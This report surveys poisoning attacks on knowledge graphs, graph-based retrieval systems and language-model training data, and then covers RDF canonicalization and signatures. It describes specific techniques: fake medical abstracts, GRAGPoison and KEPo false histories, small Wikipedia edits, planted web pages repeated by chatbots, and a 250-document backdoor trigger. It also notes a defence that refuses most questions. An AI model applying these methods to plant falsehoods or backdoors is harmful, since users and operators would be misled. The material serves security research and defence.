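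In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, a paper for the knowledge-engineering conference EKAW, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that requires only seeing the plausibility scores a link-prediction service returns. The attack is meant to make the model worse overall, not to change a particular answer. They sorted the training statements by score into ten equal groups, picked statements from one group, and replaced the subject, relation or value of each with a random alternative. They changed 2%, 4% or 6% of the graph and compared the damage with the effect of changing the same number of randomly chosen statements. They ran 9,792 experiments across eight models and five graphs, including repeated runs.

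The last two columns below give the relative loss in MRR when the attacker changes 6% of the statements, averaged over the eight models.

| Graph | Entities | Training statements | Statements per entity | Loss, random choice | Loss, choice by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP (family ties) | 104 | 8,544 | 82 | 9% | 13% |
| UMLS (medical terms) | 135 | 5,216 | 39 | 14% | 15% |
| FB15k-237 (general facts) | 14,541 | 272,115 | 19 | 6% | 9% |
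| NELL-995-h100 (facts extracted from the web) | 22,411 | 50,314 | 2 | 7% | 12% |
| WN18RR (word meanings) | 40,943 | 86,835 | 2 | 14% | 19% |

The largest single loss was 44.5%, for a model called DualE on WN18RR, but that model also lost 30.9% with random changes. The advantage of choosing by score is probably smaller than the table suggests, because Memariani and colleagues report the most damaging of the ten groups in each case, and an attacker would have to guess which group that was. They found a pattern that could help an attacker guess. In the three denser graphs, the most damaging statements tended to have fairly high scores, though often not the very highest, perhaps because many other statements support the highest-scoring ones. In the two sparse graphs, the most damaging statements more often had low scores, probably because each was among the few statements about its entities.

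The experiments used a stand-in model to produce the scores, not a real service. A service could make this attack harder by returning only a ranking instead of scores, but the methods that need only the training graph would still work.

### The Scorpius study

In all of these experiments, the attacker edits the graph directly. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can only add a paper to the literature that a program uses to build the graph. Their system, Scorpius, writes a fake abstract to make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease.

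The graph came from 3,818,528 abstracts in Medline, a database of medical papers. A program found the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each abstract and used the grammar of the sentence to work out how two of them were related. When papers disagreed, the graph kept the relation that most of them reported. It contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. An embedding model trained on the graph then ranked all the drugs for each disease.

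Yang and colleagues first added one false link between a drug and a disease directly to the knowledge graph, without writing a fake paper. The share of tested drugs ranked in the top ten for the disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. This is a weak test of the model, since they had more or less given it the answer. They then tested whether the extraction program would extract false links from fake text. For each of 2,000 pairs of unconnected drugs and diseases, they took a real abstract and swapped in the new names. Each of the four extraction methods they tried found a link for at least 30% of the pairs. Majority voting among papers doesn't help here, because the fake abstract is the only one that connects the pair.

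The full Scorpius system first searches for a missing link near the drug and the disease that would raise the drug's rank without looking implausible. The link need not connect the two directly. ChatGPT then writes an abstract around a sentence that expresses the link, and BioBART, a language model for biomedical text, rewrites the abstract. Adding one such abstract to almost four million real ones moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten for 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs.

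The default defence discards links that the embedding model scores as implausible. The drugs still rose sharply at its low and medium settings. The strict setting was much more effective, but it also discarded many genuine links and made the model's other predictions worse. Another defence used GPT-4 to detect fake abstracts, but 78.2% of the fakes passed even a strict version. These are hard tests because Scorpius used knowledge of the default defence to avoid links that defence would reject. A real attacker might not know the defence as well.

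Rare and new drugs were easier to promote. A graph built from preprints on bioRxiv, which appear without peer review, was easier to poison than one of the same size built from Medline. Larger graphs with more kinds of entities were harder to poison, but even with 120,000 entities the attack worked well against the weakest defence.

Nobody published the fake abstracts, so the study doesn't show whether a journal would have accepted one. The researchers also didn't test how anyone would use the ranking. A scientist who sees an unexpected drug in the top ten would presumably look for the evidence, and might find a single unconvincing paper. The risk is greater if another program uses the ranking, or if nobody can trace it back to the papers.

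### Would the attacks work on Wikidata?

The benchmark graphs are tiny. FB15k-237 has about 0.05% as many entities as Freebase, which had more than 30 million, according to Zhang and colleagues. Changing 2% of even a billion Wikidata statements would take 20 million edits, as many as the whole site receives in about 23 days. An attack that tries to make a model worse overall isn't realistic there, because somebody would notice long before it was finished.

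A targeted attack needs only a few edits for each prediction, whatever the size of the graph. A larger graph is harder to attack only if it contains more statements about the targeted entity. Wikidata presumably contains enough statements about Bulgaria to outweigh one false value, but an obscure chemical or a minor politician may have only a handful, as words in WN18RR do. An attacker with a commercial motive may also care most about entities with few statements, such as a new drug.

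Wikidata and Medline are public, so an attacker can train a model on them and use its vectors to choose false statements. This model won't exactly match a company's private one, especially if the company adds its own data, but some attack methods need only the graph, which suggests that an exact copy isn't necessary.

Curation would stop many of the false additions. Several methods choose a replacement entity at random or because its vector is far from the correct one, so the resulting statement is often nonsense. In the experiments, every edit reaches the training data, but on Wikidata a patroller may undo it first. Scorpius and the newer methods that look for plausible statements would get through more often, though no study has tested them against Wikidata's patrollers.

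Deletions may be harder to catch than additions, and they were much more effective attacks in most experiments. A dump doesn't show that somebody has removed a value, and under the open-world assumption a missing value isn't an error. A consumer could compare each dump with the previous one and review the deletions before retraining.

### Defences for embedding models

Most defences discard suspicious statements, change the training, or combine several models. *Filtering* means removing the statements that fit worst with the rest of the graph. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) tested this on models that answer multi-step questions, for example about cyberattacks. Removing even 10% of the facts gave little extra protection, and heavy filtering harmed the model for a sparse graph. In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023), filtering weakened attacks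 that relied on false facts, but had less effect when the attacker could also tamper with the question. Filtering is inherently less reliable if the model that judges plausibility has already trained on the false statements. It also removes unusual true facts.

*Robust training* adds altered examples, with their correct answers, to the training data so that the model learns to cope with them. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* used altered questions, which lowered top-answer accuracy on drug-repurposing questions by more than 11 percentage points. It gave no protection against false facts in the graph, because those attacks don't alter the question. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* found robust training much less effective against attacks on particular questions than against attacks that depended on a hidden trigger. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via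 Denoising* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to tolerate noisy statements and small shifts in the vectors. This should help with ordinary errors, but it may help less against statements chosen to do harm, because they aren't random.

The best figures for defending against false statements come from having several models vote on each prediction. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a test of this defense against an attack called MaSS, using 100 TransE models, each trained on a different part of the graph. According to the survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), MaSS adds plausible statements without access to the model and leaves the model's other predictions largely intact. Voting cut the attack's success rate from 92.3% to 8.7%, or to 14.3% when the attacker adapted by concentrating on well-connected entities. Training the 100 models took 18 hours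 on one graphics processor, and each query took 0.8 seconds on eight. Voting can also guarantee that a prediction will withstand a certain number of changes, but not when the vote is close.

It is less clear that voting would stop an attack that needs only one false statement. *The Deterministic Horizon* recommends training each model on 70% to 90% of the graph. At 70%, a single false statement would be in the training data of about 70 of the 100 models, enough to win the vote if it misled them all. If an attack needs five statements together, only about 17 models would have all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Smaller shares would give better protection, but each model would have less to learn from.

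A consumer can also train separate models on different sources and compare their answers. A drug that ranks in the top ten in a model trained on preprints but 900th in one trained on peer-reviewed papers would deserve a closer look. There don't seem to be any published figures on how many attacks this would catch. The comparison works only if the sources are independent, and many aren't. If a Wikidata editor copies a false value from a Wikipedia fact box, DBpedia may well contain it too, and models trained on the two graphs could agree on the same wrong answer.

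## How do false statements reach the answers of language models?

A language model can repeat a false statement that a program fetched for the question or that the model learned in training. If someone asks a chatbot for Bulgaria's anthem and the chatbot looks it up in Wikidata, the reply may contain a vandalised value. Once a volunteer corrects Wikidata, the next lookup returns "Mila Rodino". But if the false anthem was in the model's training text, correcting Wikidata leaves the error in the model, as it does with an embedding model.

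In the first method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents or statements and adds them to the question before the model answers. RAG is much easier to test than training because the experimenter only has to change the data and ask again.

### From a film to a country

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, use the question "Which country is the movie Manchester By The Sea filmed in?" Suppose that a knowledge graph contains these statements:

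```
ex:ManchesterByTheSea   ex:filmedIn    ex:Manchester .
ex:Manchester           ex:locatedIn   ex:Massachusetts .
ex:Massachusetts        ex:locatedIn   ex:UnitedStates .
ex:England              ex:locatedIn   ex:UnitedKingdom .
```

A typical system answers the question in four steps:

1. It matches the title in the question to the film's entry in the graph.
2. It chooses a sequence of properties that might lead to an answer, here "filmed in" followed by "located in" twice.
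3. It follows that sequence through the graph and collects the statements along the way, ending at the United States.
4. It writes the statements out as text and gives them to a language model together with the question.

Now an attacker adds one statement, that Manchester is located in England. Step 3 finds a second path, which ends at the United Kingdom, and the model may give that as its answer. The false statement doesn't mention the film, so someone who checks the film's entry will find nothing wrong. The statement also looks true because England has a much larger Manchester, and an honest editor could easily make the same mistake.

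### Twenty false statements per question

In the experiments, the attacker could read the graph and add statements to it but not delete any. The attacker knew the question but not the correct answer, and could use only entities and properties already in the graph. For each question, GPT-4 generated five wrong but plausible answers. Another language model, trained on the graph, generated sequences of properties that might lead to an answer. The attack followed each sequence up to its last step and attached a wrong answer there. It added at most four statements per wrong answer, or 20 per question, to extracts from Freebase that averaged about 4,200 statements.

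Zhao and colleagues tested four systems on questions from two standard sets, WebQSP and the harder CWQ. RoG and GCR retrieve paths, as in the film example, while SubgraphRAG and G-retriever collect a small piece of the graph around the question. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it gives. "Exact" is the share of questions with an entirely correct list of answers.

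| System | Questions | F1 before | F1, random additions | F1, attack | Exact before | Exact, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 70.3% | 67.4% | 38.1% | 45.8% | 8.9% |
| RoG | CWQ | 54.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% | 47.2% | 26.7% |
| GCR | WebQSP | 71.1% | 70.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 34.5% |
| GCR | CWQ | 52.3% | 50.0% | 46.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |
| SubgraphRAG | WebQSP | 66.9% | 66.1% | 50.2% | 51.3% | 27.5% |
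| SubgraphRAG | CWQ | 49.7% | 47.4% | 41.8% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| G-retriever | WebQSP | 52.4% | 52.2% | 46.3% | 31.9% | 25.9% |

(G-retriever was too slow to test on CWQ.)

The "exact" columns overstate the attack's effect, because a list with a single extra answer counts as wrong. Under attack, RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 76% of the WebQSP questions, compared with 86% before. One question was which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post, which is Chile. RoG originally answered Spanish. After the attack added statements such as "Chile, languages spoken, Italian", it answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. The attack does more harm to a user who reads only the first answer, because RoG put a planted answer first for 43% of the WebQSP questions, and the other three systems did so for 14% to 19%.

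RoG may have done badly partly because the attacker had unusually good information about it. RoG's makers have published the model it uses to plan its paths, and the attacker used that same model to suggest sequences of properties. The planted statements therefore tended to lie where RoG would search.

For RoG and SubgraphRAG, the retrieval step returned at least one planted statement for more than 90% of the questions, but the language model didn't use many of them. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one. Changing the language model made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues gave RoG's retrieved statements to six models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, F1 fell by 36% to 46%. None of the six is recent. The systems also searched only a small extract of Freebase, so it isn't clear how often a system that searches a whole graph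 would find the planted statements.

### Graphs that a language model builds from text

Many organisations have plenty of documents but no knowledge graph. Microsoft's open-source program GraphRAG builds one from them. It splits the documents into passages, and a language model lists and briefly describes the entities and relations in each passage. GraphRAG merges these lists into one graph and groups closely connected entities into communities, which the language model summarises. To answer a question, the program retrieves the best-matching descriptions, summaries and passages. LightRAG is a simpler program that works similarly.

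An attacker can add false statements to a graph built from documents by getting text into those documents, without editing the graph itself. To remove the statements later, the operator has to delete that text and rebuild the graph.

Building a graph gives some protection against older attacks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, tried PoisonedRAG, an attack on ordinary RAG that plants passages containing the expected question and a wrong answer. It worked less well on GraphRAG. The language model sometimes left the false claim out of the graph, or wrote the correct description when given both versions. GraphRAG also favours entities with many connections, which a newly invented claim lacks.

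They then designed an attack for GraphRAG called GRAGPoison. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that uses a technique called DLL injection. The answers to how to detect Stuxnet and how to stop it both depend on that fact. GRAGPoison plants text in which Stuxnet uses process hollowing instead, so both answers are wrong. It also plants supporting claims about process hollowing to give that technique more connections in the graph. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on four sets of questions.

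| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 74.5% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 73.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 95.0% |

The simple defences tested against GRAGPoison did little. Rewording the question lowered the attack's success rate by at most 3 percentage points, and letting the model use its own knowledge lowered it by at most 6. Comparing the reasoning behind three answers to the same question stopped roughly a tenth of the attacks in geography and medicine but none in cybersecurity.

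### Changing a few words

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, studied an attacker who only edits existing documents, as a vandal on Wikipedia might. Their targeted attack looks for the community in which an entity from the question is well connected and the summary is short, so that a small edit has a large effect. A language model then rewrites a few of that community's source passages. The attack produced the attacker's answer for 93.1% of the questions about *The Little Prince*, 89.5% about Wikipedia's article on the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and 91.2% about its article on Japan's asset price bubble.

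The paper's summary reports the 93.1% alongside an edit of only 48 words out of 94,496. That was the smallest edit for any question about the book, and the average was 155 words. For the article on the financial crisis, the average edit was 325 words out of 40,223, or about 0.8%, and a volunteer who watches the page could well notice a change of that size.

The other attack targets words that link mentions of the same thing, mostly pronouns and phrases such as "the president". If an edit makes one of these slightly vague, the program may create two entities where there should be one, which breaks a path that ran through that entity. Changing 60 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War left the graph with about as many relations as before, but only 28% of the original ones remained. In tests of this attack, accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with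 LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it only to 85% with both.

The tests had only 20 to 30 questions per document, so a fall from 95% to 85% may be only two or three questions. Wen and colleagues also don't report how much the graph changes when GraphRAG builds it twice from the same text. A language model rarely extracts the same relations each time, so some of the missing 72% might have disappeared anyway.

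*GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) reports that deleting the statements that connect one fact to the next, combined with manipulating the questions, made GraphRAG retrieve less of the evidence it needed. It suggests keeping alternative paths to the same evidence, so that GraphRAG can still find it when one link is missing.

### False news of a change

A planted claim is more convincing if it appears to update the truth instead of contradicting it. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote false histories that begin with a real fact and end with the attacker's claim. A false history of Bulgaria's anthem might start with the adoption of "Mila Rodino" in 1964, describe a campaign to replace it, and end with parliament adopting "Despacito" last month. The text agrees with the genuine documents about the past and mentions the same entities, so GraphRAG connects it to the rest of the graph.

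Chen and colleagues explain the effect with *conditional perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a new text Y is to a language model that already has the text X:

perplexity(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/n)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to Y after X, and n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in Y. Suppose a false claim is 10 tokens long and has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so its perplexity is 100. If a 10-token story with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ comes before the claim and makes it almost certain to follow, all 20 tokens together have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ and a perplexity of about 3.

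Some of that fall comes simply from averaging over more tokens. Even if the story were as improbable as the bare claim, at 10⁻²⁰, the perplexity would fall to 10. The argument is therefore weaker than it seems, but the idea behind it has experimental support. GRAGPoison also dates its false relations later than the true ones. When Liang and colleagues removed the dates, its success rate fell by about 18 percentage points on average, more than when they removed any of four other techniques for planting a false relation. The supporting claims had a larger effect than the dates. Using three of them instead of none raised the success rate by 40% to 60%.

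### Weaker results on building regulations

The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on one system under the same rules. The system used LightRAG to answer questions about British building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. One prediction, set out before the first attack, was that poisoning relations, as GRAGPoison does, would work better than planting passages that contain the question.

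With five planted passages per question, the attack on relations succeeded on 22 of 150 questions and the simpler attack on 33. The difference could be chance, but both rates are far below those in *GraphRAG under Fire*. The thesis left out the relation attack's claim to be more recent, which had raised the original's success rate considerably, so the result isn't quite a failed replication. The thesis also counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the false value and no part of the correct one. By the looser test of whether the correct value had disappeared, the attacks worked for between 50% and 62% of the answers.

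The strict rule also hid the most worrying result. In the thesis's separate test on three regulations, all 18 answers repeated planted, fake notices of a 2026 amendment. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm, attributed it to the 2019 edition, but said an amendment had since changed it to 900 mm. The scoring program marked many such answers as correct because they contained the right number, although a builder following them would have used the wrong one.

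The most effective defence was a list of approved documents with their hashes. The program dropped any retrieved passage whose document wasn't on the list. This cut the success rate of the relation attack from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised the share of correct answers to the targeted questions from 42% to 86%. Another defence checked whether the cited evidence supported each sentence of the answer, and withheld the answer if it didn't. Configurations with this check refused 69% to 80% of the targeted questions, and their accuracy on the other questions fell by 58 to 74 percentage points. A low attack success rate may therefore just mean that the system has stopped answering most questions.

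The list of approved documents also has a gap, because LightRAG's descriptions of entities and relations merge text from several documents without recording which ones. To test how much unapproved text gets through, He added a genuine amendment to the system but left it off the list. Without the amendment, the system answered 3 of 20 questions about it correctly. With the amendment present but unapproved, it answered 17 correctly, mostly because the amendment's wording reached the model through the descriptions. False text can reach the model the same way. To prevent this, an operator would have to check documents before the program builds the graph from them.

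Other evidence on defences is mixed. According to He's literature review, a later version of *GraphRAG under Fire* found that labelling each source's credibility cut GRAGPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. The review also describes a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack weakened as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. Size mattered much less for GRAGPoison, whose success rate on MuSiQue fell only from 92.5% to 89.2% when the collection quadrupled.

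### Owners who falsify their own graphs

A publisher may put false statements into its own graph on purpose. A drug company's graph of compounds and diseases can be very expensive to build, and a thief who copies it can use it in a RAG system that the company never sees. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) propose that owners add plausible false statements before any theft. Each statement in the graph carries an encrypted tag showing whether it is false. The owner's system uses a key to remove the false statements before the language model gets them, but a thief without the key can't tell which ones to remove.

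To limit the number of additions, the method looks for the smallest set of entities that includes at least one end of every statement in the graph. It attaches false statements to those entities, using an embedding model to invent relations and a language model to invent entities, and keeps the false statements that change answers most. In tests on four datasets, a system with the stolen copy answered about 5% of questions correctly. With the key, the answers were the same as before, and queries took at most 14% longer. Anomaly detectors found fewer than 4.1% of the false statements. Even after more advanced attempts to clean the graph, accuracy with the stolen copy reached 17.7%.

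The idea is for private graphs, but copies spread. If a thief publishes the stolen graph, or an employee shares it without the key, a consumer could load thousands of false statements that the owner wrote to be hard to detect. The copy would match the owner's original exactly, and the owner's signature on it would be valid. An owner who lost the key would struggle, as the thief would, to tell the false statements from the true ones.

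### Planted pages in AI search

A chatbot that searches the web uses RAG on ordinary pages, so planting a false statement can be as easy as publishing one. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described doing this in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI – and it only took 20 minutes*. Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put Germain first, citing a championship that didn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. A day is too short for a company to train and release a new model, so the chatbots that repeated the claim must have retrieved it.

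Nobody else had written about the subject, so the fake page was the only source. Political claims usually have competing sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, in 33% of its tests. Some answers linked to the network's articles, which suggests that the chatbots had retrieved them, but it is unclear how the claims reached the other answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports false claims in only 5% of the answers collected from four chatbots. NewsGuard had built its prompts around claims that the network was known to spread, which probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources have published little on the question. Obscure entities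 in a knowledge graph are easy targets for a similar reason.

### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

Planted text can also end up in training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest experiment on this, published in October 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase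 and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

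The experiment planted a reaction to a phrase rather than a false belief, so it doesn't show that 250 pages about "Despacito" would change what a model answers about Bulgaria's anthem. The trigger phrase rarely appears in ordinary text, so nothing else in the training data teaches the model a different response to it, whereas every true mention of "Mila Rodino" would weaken the false answer. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. In a related test, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

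*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of surviving collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. An automated program could post that many comments, but the activity would be conspicuous.

### False facts learned in training

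Experiments suggest that false facts are harder to plant than a trigger. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, on documents about 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of the facts with one document per fact, 28% with a hundred, and only 32% with 500. The training data consisted entirely of these documents, so the false facts did not have to compete with other text, as they would in a web-sized dataset.

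In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues mixed false claims into a large dataset. In one test, they replaced 0.001% of the training text, a million tokens out of 100 billion, with misinformation about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for $5. The trained model produced 4.8% more harmful content, a modest effect. If only 0.13% of an attacker's comments survived into the data, the attacker would need to post about 1.5 million to get 2,000 included. But the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

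The same team used a biomedical knowledge graph to screen a model's answers. Their program breaks an answer into statements, such as "drug X treats disease Y", and flags any it can't match to the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. The reported F1 score of 85.7% implies that about one in five flagged passages was harmless.

This check depends entirely on the graph. The fake abstracts in the Scorpius study were designed to put false links between drugs and diseases into a graph of this kind, and a screening program using the altered graph would approve the false claims. The program also treats anything missing from the graph as suspect, contrary to the open-world assumption, so it will flag a correct answer about a new drug that isn't in the graph yet.

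## Can a hash or a signature show that linked data is unchanged?

A program that checks a language model's answers against a knowledge graph depends on nobody having altered the graph. Hashes and signatures can reveal an alteration, but RDF usually has to be canonicalized first.

### Why a file's hash is not enough

The hash of the Sofia archive's songbook file changes if someone relabels the blank node, writes out the `ex:` addresses in full, lists the statements in a different order or saves the file in another format, but the songbook's meaning stays the same. Reordering alone can produce about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ versions of a file with only 20 statements.

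A file hash works well for a consumer who uses a dump exactly as downloaded. Herman and Hogan point out that it stops working when a program converts the file on the way, for example from JSON-LD to a compact binary format. The consumer then needs a hash of the statements, which takes three steps: relabeling the blank nodes in a standard way, sorting the statements, and hashing the result.

The relabelling is the hard part. Herman and Hogan note that methods published in 2003 and 2014 don't handle every dataset correctly. W3C's working group considered two newer algorithms, one by Hogan and one by Rachel Arnold and Dave Longley, and chose Arnold and Longley's, largely because developers were already using it. The algorithm became a W3C Recommendation, the consortium's term for a finished standard, in May 2024. *RDF Dataset Canonicalization* (Longley, 2024) describes it under the name RDFC-1.0.

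### Canonicalizing a dataset with two blank nodes

One of the standard's own examples has four statements and two blank nodes:

```
ex:p    ex:q   _:e0 .
ex:p    ex:r   _:e1 .
_:e0    ex:s   ex:u .
_:e1    ex:t   ex:u .
```

The algorithm can't rely on the labels `_:e0` and `_:e1`, because another program may have chosen different ones. It identifies each blank node by the statements that mention it:

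1. It collects the statements that mention the node.
2. In those statements, it writes the node itself as `_:a` and any other blank node as `_:z`.
3. It sorts the resulting lines, joins them and computes their SHA-256 hash. This is the node's *first-degree hash*.
4. It puts the first-degree hashes in order. Each node whose hash is unique gets the next label in the series `_:c14n0`, `_:c14n1` and so on. ("c14n" is short for "canonicalization", which has 14 letters between the c and the n.)

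| Blank node | Lines to hash | First-degree hash | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_:e0` | `ex:p ex:q _:a .` and `_:a ex:s ex:u .` | 21d1dd5b… | `_:c14n0` |
| `_:e1` | `ex:p ex:r _:a .` and `_:a ex:t ex:u .` | 6fa0b9bd… | `_:c14n1` |

(The hashes are for the full addresses, which the example abbreviates.) The algorithm then puts the new labels into the dataset, writes one statement per line with fixed spacing, and sorts the lines:

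```
ex:p ex:q _:c14n0 .
ex:p ex:r _:c14n1 .
_:c14n0 ex:s ex:u .
_:c14n1 ex:t ex:u .
```

An application can now hash this text to get one value for the whole dataset. If a program had swapped the labels `_:e0` and `_:e1` or shuffled the lines, the text and its hash would still come out the same. If someone had changed `ex:s` to another property, the hash would be different.

RDFC-1.0 removes differences in labels, order and layout, but not in how values are written. It treats the integers "1" and "01" as different, so a program that rewrites "01" as "1" will change the hash. Language tags can cause the same problem, because RDF treats `en-GB` and `en-gb` as the same tag but some programs convert tags to lower case and others don't. The standard also covers only RDF 1.1 and may need revision once RDF 1.2 is finished.

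### When two blank nodes look alike

Two nodes can have the same first-degree hash. In another example from the standard, two blank nodes point at each other:

```
_:e0   ex:next   _:e1 .
_:e0   ex:prev   _:e1 .
_:e1   ex:next   _:e0 .
_:e1   ex:prev   _:e0 .
```

The statements are identical from either node's position, so both nodes get the hash 60dc8fc7…. The algorithm then computes an *N-degree hash* for each node, which covers everything the node connects to through other blank nodes.

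The algorithm starts at `_:e0` and gives it the temporary label `_:b0`. It describes each link between `_:e0` and `_:e1` by the position of `_:e1` in the statement, the property, and the first-degree hash of `_:e1`, then hashes that description. For the first link, in which `_:e1` is the value of `ex:next`, the hash is 20bb0897…. There are four such hashes because `_:e1` appears as both subject and value of two properties. The algorithm works through them in sorted order. When it first reaches `_:e1`, it labels that node `_:b1`, explores the graph from there, and adds the results to a string. The hash of the finished string, e332b4b5…, is the N-degree hash of `_:e0`.

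Starting from `_:e1` gives the same hash because the two nodes are symmetric. This tie doesn't affect the result, since the four sorted lines are the same whichever node becomes `_:c14n0`.

When a dataset has only two blank nodes, a tie always means that they are interchangeable, because the first-degree hashes already cover every statement about them. With more nodes, the N-degree step can distinguish tied nodes. Suppose an anthem has two unnamed composers, each with an unnamed teacher, and the dataset gives a birth year for only one teacher. The composers tie at first because each teacher appears as `_:z`. But the teachers have different first-degree hashes, so they get permanent labels straight away. The N-degree step then follows each composer's link to a differently labelled teacher, which gives the composers different hashes.

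### Poison datasets

The N-degree step can take a very long time. When several unlabelled nodes look alike from the node being examined, the algorithm tries them in every order and keeps the order that gives the shortest string, or the one that sorts first if lengths are equal. Suppose a dataset has only 110 statements, which record that each of eleven people with no IRIs or names knows the other ten. From any one of them, the others are indistinguishable, so the algorithm has 10!, or 3,628,800, orders to try, with further exploration needed within each.

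No simple trick avoids this, because a program that could quickly canonicalize any dataset could also quickly solve the *graph isomorphism problem*, which is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. It would only have to compare their canonical texts. Longley says experts believe this problem is hard in the worst case.

An attacker can send a "poison" dataset designed to make the canonicalization algorithm run for a long time. A signature doesn't prevent this, because the receiving program has to canonicalize the data before it can check the signature. Anyone who can submit data can therefore mount the attack without a valid key.

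RDFC-1.0 requires programs to defend themselves by stopping early and reporting an error. They can, for example, limit how often the N-degree step runs, in proportion to the number of blank nodes. According to Longley, typical data rarely needs more than a couple of runs per blank node, so a limit somewhat above that should rarely reject a legitimate dataset. However, if two programs set different limits, one could fail to check a signature that the other can check. An application can also reject data that doesn't have the expected structure before canonicalizing it. For example, a program that expects a product record can reject a description of eleven unnamed acquaintances.

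Longley writes that most datasets canonicalize fairly quickly and that real data rarely, if ever, produces the worst case, but the standard gives no running times to support this. The claim is plausible for datasets that use IRIs throughout, because canonicalization without blank nodes is little more than sorting lines. Publishers who expect others to check their data can make canonicalization easier by using IRIs instead of blank nodes.

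### Making and checking a signature

W3C's standard for signing linked data, Verifiable Credential Data Integrity 1.0, was a Recommendation by May 2025, according to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0*. Its main purpose is to sign verifiable credentials, such as digital diplomas and driving licences, but it works for other records too. The archive could sign a record about Bulgaria like this (slightly shortened):

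```
{
  "@context": "ex:context",
  "id": "ex:Bulgaria",
  "anthem": "Mila Rodino",
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "cryptosuite": "eddsa-rdfc-2022",
    "created": "2026-01-05T09:00:00Z",
    "verificationMethod": "ex:key1",
    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
    "proofValue": "z4oey5q2M3XK..."
  }
}
```

The `cryptosuite` field names the method. "eddsa" is the type of signature, "rdfc" is RDF canonicalization, and 2022 is roughly when its designers proposed the method. To make the proof, the archive's software uses the context to turn the record into RDF statements, canonicalizes them, hashes the result and signs the hash with the archive's private key. The signature goes into `proofValue`.

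A consumer's program sets the proof aside, canonicalizes and hashes the record in the same way, and checks the signature with the public key that `verificationMethod` points to. It also has to check who owns that key, because a stranger can publish a false record in the archive's name with a mathematically valid signature made with their own key. The January 2026 version of W3C's editors' draft of the specification therefore advises checking that the key's owner is the issuer named in the record.

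The `proofPurpose` field records why the signer made the signature. Without it, a website could ask someone to sign a message to log in, then present the result as a signed statement.

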